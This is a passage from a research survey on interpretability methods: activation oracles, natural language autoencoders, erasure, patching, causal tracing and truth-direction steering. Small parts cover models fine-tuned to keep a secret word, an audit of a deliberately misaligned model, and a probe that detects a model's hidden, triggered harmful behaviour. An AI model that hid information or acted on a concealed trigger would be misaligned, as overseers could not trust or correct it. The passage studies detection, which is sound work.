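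Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training so that reconstructing the text would help an oracle less. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received hidden states from the first part only. They also trained on text the target had written itself, used five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors. On their own set of tests, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions made the largest single difference.

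None of those tests measures stored facts. The PersonaQA item covers the instructions in the target's system prompt. The most useful test for separating hidden states from text is to give the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and check whether its answers change.

Bauer and colleagues mention an early comparison that bears on privileged information. They trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the hidden states, and it did about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. Even a reliable tie would be ambiguous, because the text-only model was a copy of the target and could compute similar hidden states from the text. A tie would show that a tester with the text doesn't need the hidden states to answer these questions, but not that the words alone contain the answers.

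In tests, an oracle trained on a narrow task consistently matched a linear probe but never clearly beat it. A tester therefore has little reason to prefer an oracle for a question with a fixed set of answers, since the oracle takes far more compute to train.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text reconstruction as the method itself. One model reconstructs the text from the hidden state of its last token, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, this method scored 0.61 on questions about the original text, compared with 0.42 for an Activation Oracle and 0.48 for LatentQA. Some of the lead may come from the grading, because the model that graded the answers had also supplied the rewards in training.

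The questions are about the content of the text, so these scores do not measure the target's stored facts. The method is a stronger reconstruction baseline than the one Li and colleagues used for single tokens. A tester can also read the reconstructed text to see whether it contained the answer or the second model added it.

### Concepts that a probe finds and an oracle misses

A verbaliser can also fail to report something that is in the hidden states. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained some oracles on the original model's hidden states and others on those of a secret-keeping copy.

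Training the oracle on a model with a secret word made it worse at naming secrets. For models that had trained only on the hinting game, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When a target had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model favoured "moon", and one trained on a "moon" model favoured "leaf". The oracle probably learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present in every training example, whatever the question.

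Some of the 94% may come from the text. In one of the five test conditions, the hidden states came from the target's own hints, and anyone who reconstructs a good hint may be able to guess the word from it. This can't explain the gap between the oracles, since they all received hidden states from the same texts.

Linear probes on the target models' hidden states identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the target was answering an unrelated question. But Bersia and Gaintseva warn that the same fine-tuned models appeared in the training and test data. There were only four models per word, so the probe could have learned to recognise each model by some side effect of its fine-tuning. Testing the probe on models left out of its training would have checked for this.

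Near the oracle's last layers, a probe could still identify the secret word well above chance, although the oracle's output ranked it low. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable again. The information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer, so an oracle's failure to state a fact is poor evidence that the target lacks it.

### How much confidence an answer deserves

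Oracles usually give an answer even when they are guessing. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of telling good answers from bad ones in the secret-word game. They tested four oracles, ranging from 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 6,000 questions each. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four.

| Source of the confidence score | AUC |
|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 |
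| Probability of the written answer | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 0.92–0.96 |

The written confidence number was useless, because one oracle answered "100" almost every time and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement among samples is a good alternative when the tester has no list of possible answers. In a similar test by Bauer and colleagues, keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but only about a fifth of the cases met that threshold.

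Scoring the candidates also raised the oracles' accuracy, from 22% to 59% for Gemma-2-9B and from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-8B. Most wrong answers in free text had been words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real candidates. A factual benchmark usually comes with a list of possible answers, so a tester should have the verbaliser score all of them. The baselines must then choose from the same list.

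### How researchers evaluated natural language autoencoders

The main score for a natural language autoencoder is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the reconstructor explains. Initial training on summaries gives an $R^2$ of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't show that any particular statement in a description is true. The reconstructor is also a language model, so if a description mentions only a question about Uganda's capital, the reconstructor may supply the link to Kampala from its own weights and still come close to the original vector. A false detail can also lower the score only slightly if the rest of the description is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such invented details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme was usually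 right, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

They also checked whether, during training, the descriptions became more informative about details a reader could infer from the conversation, such as the user's gender or occupation. In case studies of Claude Opus 4.6, they compared descriptions with other evidence. When an early version answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with replies in the original language. On a benchmark where an automated investigator has to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, the investigator did better with access to the descriptions.

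These checks support using the descriptions to form hypotheses about a model's behaviour. They don't measure how many facts about the world a description reveals, or test whether a prompt would have revealed the same ones. The training rewards any information that helps rebuild the vector, not stored facts in particular, and much of that information is probably the content of the text.

### Giving the two models different facts

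To separate these explanations, a tester can train both models on the same invented people but give each model different facts about them. For example, the tester might fine-tune the target on texts in which Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria, and the verbaliser on texts in which he comes from Lumina. All the country names appear in both models' training texts, so neither model has to spell an unfamiliar word. The tester then gives the target the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and the verbaliser scores every country on the list.

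If the verbaliser picks Veloria for Brixuna and the target's version for most other people, it must be getting the facts from the hidden states. If it picks Lumina, it has recovered the name and answered from its own memory. Answers that match neither version more often than chance are guesses. The verbaliser's training data should leave out some people, because a conflicting memory might stop it from reporting information in the hidden states that it would otherwise report.

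For a stricter test, the tester can train a second target model on the same people with the facts reassigned again, and keep the verbaliser unchanged. The names, the prompt and the verbaliser's memory are then the same in both runs, so if the verbaliser's answers change to match the new facts, the change must come from the hidden states.

| Baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ask the target directly | Which facts it learned, and whether a prompt is enough to find them |
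| Ask the verbaliser, with the name as text | Its own memory and guesses |
| Reconstruct the text from the hidden states, then ask the verbaliser | What it could answer from the recovered name |
| Run the verbaliser on a copy of the target that never learned the facts | How often it is right without any help from the target |
| Train a linear probe on some people and test it on others | Whether a much simpler method can read the facts |

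The comparison with a linear probe requires far more people than the 200 in the fantasy experiment. With 1,000 people and ten equally common answers, the tester can train the probe on 80 people per answer and keep 200 for the test. Random guessing would then score 10% on average, with a standard error of about 2 points, so a true accuracy of 20% would be easy to detect.

The verbaliser and the model it describes should be copies of the same original. When Li and colleagues gave Llama's hidden states to a verbaliser based on Ministral, LatentQA's accuracy fell to 20% or less on all six tasks. If the two models are unrelated, a failure may therefore come from poor translation of the hidden states rather than from missing facts.

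Facts about invented people are easy to control, but a model may store what it learned from 500 texts about Gravos Brixuna differently from facts it picked up in ordinary training. Li and colleagues suggest two ways to use real facts. A tester can choose questions that the target and the verbaliser answer differently, then check whether the target's hidden states change the verbaliser's answer, much as Ashuach and colleagues did with probes. Or the tester can use a target with a later training cutoff than the verbaliser, so that only the target could have learned about recent events. Both versions still need the prompt baseline, because facts that the target can state when asked don't justify training a verbaliser.

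## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A classifier probe can show that information is decodable, meaning that the probe can predict a property from the hidden states. The model uses that information only if its output would change without it. For example, a probe may predict Paris's time zone from a hidden state while the model answers a question about the city's language without using the time zone.

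In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer to tell whether a word began a phrase. Its accuracy was 85.1%, while always giving the more common answer would score 59.3%. The researchers then removed the information about phrase starts from that layer and had BERT predict words that were visible in its input. BERT's accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so it had not needed the information at that point. When the words were hidden, removing the information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random information lowered it only to 57.5%, so BERT may have relied slightly on phrase starts in that setting. It may also have used them in earlier layers.

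### Erasing the information

The simplest way to erase what a probe reads is to subtract the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along the probe's weight vector $w$:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The probe now gives every hidden state the same score, but a newly trained probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training probes and removing their directions until a new probe scored within a point of always guessing the most common label. They call the whole test amnesic probing.

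Each removal also damages whatever else the direction encodes. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
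| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT clearly relied on parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues conclude that it also relied on grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because erasing them left only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing random directions did nearly as much harm.

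The second control gave the model the correct labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer. For parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the missing tags can explain the damage. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other information.

Removing fewer directions causes less of this damage. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for the smallest change that leaves no covariance between the hidden state and the label. For a yes-or-no label, it simplifies to

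$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The formula gives both groups the same average by removing a single direction, while Elazar and colleagues removed 36 for phrase starts. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that just subtracting the part along $\delta$ has the same effect if the numbers in the hidden state are standardised and uncorrelated. In real hidden states they are correlated, so the covariance matrix matters.

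Information about the label can remain even when the two groups have equal averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above the other, because AUC depends on more than the averages. A nonlinear classifier may also recover the label. A tester should therefore train new probes on the erased states before drawing conclusions from the model's output.

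An unchanged output is also weak evidence that the model ignores a property. Barez and colleagues note that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer in another way. This is a serious concern when a fact is erased halfway through a model. It was less of a concern in the phrase example, because the erased states went straight to BERT's word-prediction layer and no other token could supply the missing information.

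### Swapping hidden states between two subjects

Activation patching replaces a hidden state from one run of the model with the corresponding state from another. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the hidden states. Finally, they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time inserting one state from the Toronto run, and measured how far the answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

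The states with a large effect were those at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model answers. Marks and Tegmark trained their truth probes on the states at the end of the statement, where the model had processed the whole claim but not yet answered.

A good control is to insert the hidden state of a subject that should not change the answer. Like Toronto's, Boston's hidden state differs from Chicago's, but "The city of Boston is in Canada" is still false. If Boston's state also pushed the model towards "TRUE", the shift would be due to replacing the state, not to the city's location.

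Causal tracing, by Meng and colleagues (2022), is a version of patching that uses noise instead of a second subject. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens lowers this to 0.001. The tester restores some of the original states and calculates how much of the lost probability returns:

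$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5.

Restoring one layer at a time can miss most of how a model recalls a fact. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring any single feed-forward block had an effect no higher than about 0.03. Restoring feed-forward blocks 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78, and adding the attention block of layer 0 raised it to 0.94.

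In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject's name. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 facts that the model answered correctly. They first copied the name's hidden state from one layer into all later layers and found the earliest layer for which the answer stayed correct. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

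They then tried skipping layers. For example, when asking for Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they gave the skipped layers hidden states from the same question about Bill Gates, so those layers could pass on only the wrong language. Most facts needed several layers, often not consecutive ones. For 80% of facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen, a different set of layers also worked.

This is strong evidence that one layer does not hold a whole fact, and shows why erasing information at a single layer may change nothing. However, Hochman and colleagues found the alternative routes by intervening on the models, and say it is unclear whether the models use these routes without intervention.

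Other recent studies broadly agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models and found the same two important sites in each, an early one at the last token of the subject's name and a late one where the answer appears. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that changing the relation in a question changes which parts of the attention blocks read from the subject's name. The name's hidden state therefore probably contains many attributes, from which later layers extract the one the question asks for.

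### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Swapping the whole hidden state of "Paris" for that of "Tokyo" changes every attribute at once, so it can't show that a probe has found the continent in particular. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this problem. The tester picks a few directions that are supposed to encode one attribute and swaps only the part of the hidden state along them.

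| Question about Paris | Answer if only the continent changes | Answer if everything changes |
|---|---|---|
| Which continent is it in? | Asia | Asia |
| Which language do people speak? | French | Japanese |

RAVEL's overall score is the average of two others, Cause and Iso. Cause is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute takes the new subject's value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share in which the other attributes keep their original values.

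The table shows overall scores for Llama-2-7B, with the intervention at the last token of the subject's name. The tests used either subjects or prompts that were absent from training.

| What the tester swaps | New subjects | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Latents of a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions found by a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
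| Directions trained to change the attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions also trained to preserve the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The control here is swapping the whole state, but an intervention with no effect would be harder to beat. Its Cause score would be close to 0% and its Iso score 100%, for an average of about 50%. The probe's average is therefore hard to interpret without its separate Cause and Iso scores. Methods trained directly on the results of interventions did better, and the best of them changed only about 4% of the dimensions.

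Even the best method could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods did poorly on the same pairs, so the model may store these attributes together. A probe trained to read a city's language may therefore be reading its country instead.

Huang and colleagues mostly used facts that the model states correctly when prompted, as did Hochman and colleagues. Their results about how a model recalls facts may therefore not apply to hidden knowledge.

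### Steering along a truth direction

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of swapping or removing part of it. Marks and Tegmark took the direction a truth probe had learned and scaled it so that, by the probe's measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They added it to the hidden states at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They trained most of their directions on statements about cities or numbers and tested all of them on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

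Let $D$ be the average difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". The effect of steering on false statements is

$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If $D$ is 0.6 for true statements, and steering raises it from −0.6 to 0.3 for false ones, the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 means steering makes the model accept false statements as confidently as true ones. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-13B.

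| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but when trained on the city data, the difference of averages moved false statements six times as far as logistic regression did. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction affects the output. A weak steering effect may mean that the training method picked a poor direction rather than that the model doesn't use truth. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two methods had similar effects when trained on cities.

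The last row is the most useful control. Marks and Tegmark trained that direction on text without factual claims, to separate likely endings from unlikely ones. It still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, nearly as much as the direction from the city statements. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so some of the apparent effect of truth may come from plausibility. A random vector of the same length is also worth testing, but it is much easier to beat because it is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses in a space with thousands of dimensions.

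There is some reason to expect language models to use whether a statement is true when they predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements. The model first memorised facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next.

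A probe's direction can also mix signals that the model uses with signals it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe's direction into latents. They told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers to questions about factual statements, then removed groups of latents. Removing latents that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the group's size. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

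The researchers chose the shared latents partly for their estimated influence on the answer, so some of this gap was to be expected. When they chose latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were closer (12% and 8.5%). They also checked that every reply was still "True" or "False", since breaking the model would also change its answers. Among 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and only 4 switched the other way, so the removal did not make the model more truthful.

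### States that the model never reaches by itself

An intervention may produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain how with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the model's natural hidden states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle of natural states.

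Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods and found that all three produced unnatural states. These states can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also activate connections that are inactive on ordinary text.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by adding such silent connections to four language models. They used grammar and pronoun tasks, and one of their methods was distributed alignment search, which trains directions so that swapping them produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when the added connections caused visibly abnormal activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of this method's successes depended mainly on those connections. A trained intervention can therefore find shortcuts, much as a trained probe can.

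Two standard measures of how far the new state is from natural ones did worse than guessing on the pronoun task, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. A better test restricted neurons in later layers to their normal ranges and checked whether the effect survived. Its AUC was at least 0.82 when the abnormal activity was visible in single neurons, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range.

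The problem seems rarer in models without added connections. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in single neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one grammar task, but only in a test where the search could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Researchers still disagree about how common such false successes are. Swapping a complete hidden state is safer than training a direction, because the model produced that state itself, although in a different context.

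### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers often confirm that they have found where a model stores a fact by editing the model there. Hase and colleagues tested whether this check is valid, using 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They applied causal tracing to each fact and then used ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward block, to replace the right answer with a wrong one.

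Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate might explain some of this. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

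Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing measures where hidden states carry a fact during one run, while editing depends on where a change in the weights can override that fact. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Hochman and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed at any necessary step, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

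A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Similarly, the layer where a probe works best may not be where the model stores the fact or where an intervention would have the most effect.

### When a probe needs a causal test

Whether a study needs an intervention depends on what it claims.

| Claim | Causal test | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is recoverable from the hidden states | Not needed | – |
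| The probe predicts the model's errors | Not needed | – |
| The model uses this property to produce its answer | Erasure | The same number of random directions |
| The model recalls the fact at these tokens and layers | Patching, for single layers and groups | A subject that should leave the answer unchanged |
| These directions encode one attribute only | A partial swap, with Cause and Iso | A whole-state swap, and no change at all |
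| The model judges truth along this direction | Steering | Random and plausibility directions of the same length |

A probe used as a detector only has to be accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected when a model's hidden harmful behaviour had been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99. The warning is equally useful whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads.

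Studies of hidden knowledge look for information that is available in a model but does not determine its answer, so they should not require that what a probe reads affect the normal answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases in which a model had picked the wrong value for a variable. The probe found the right value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing, so the information was available even though it had not determined the answer.

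Studies that claim both that a probe can read information from a model and that the model uses it should report the evidence for each claim separately. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B has an AUC of at least 0.995, and separately measures how much swapping the probed directions changes the model's answers.
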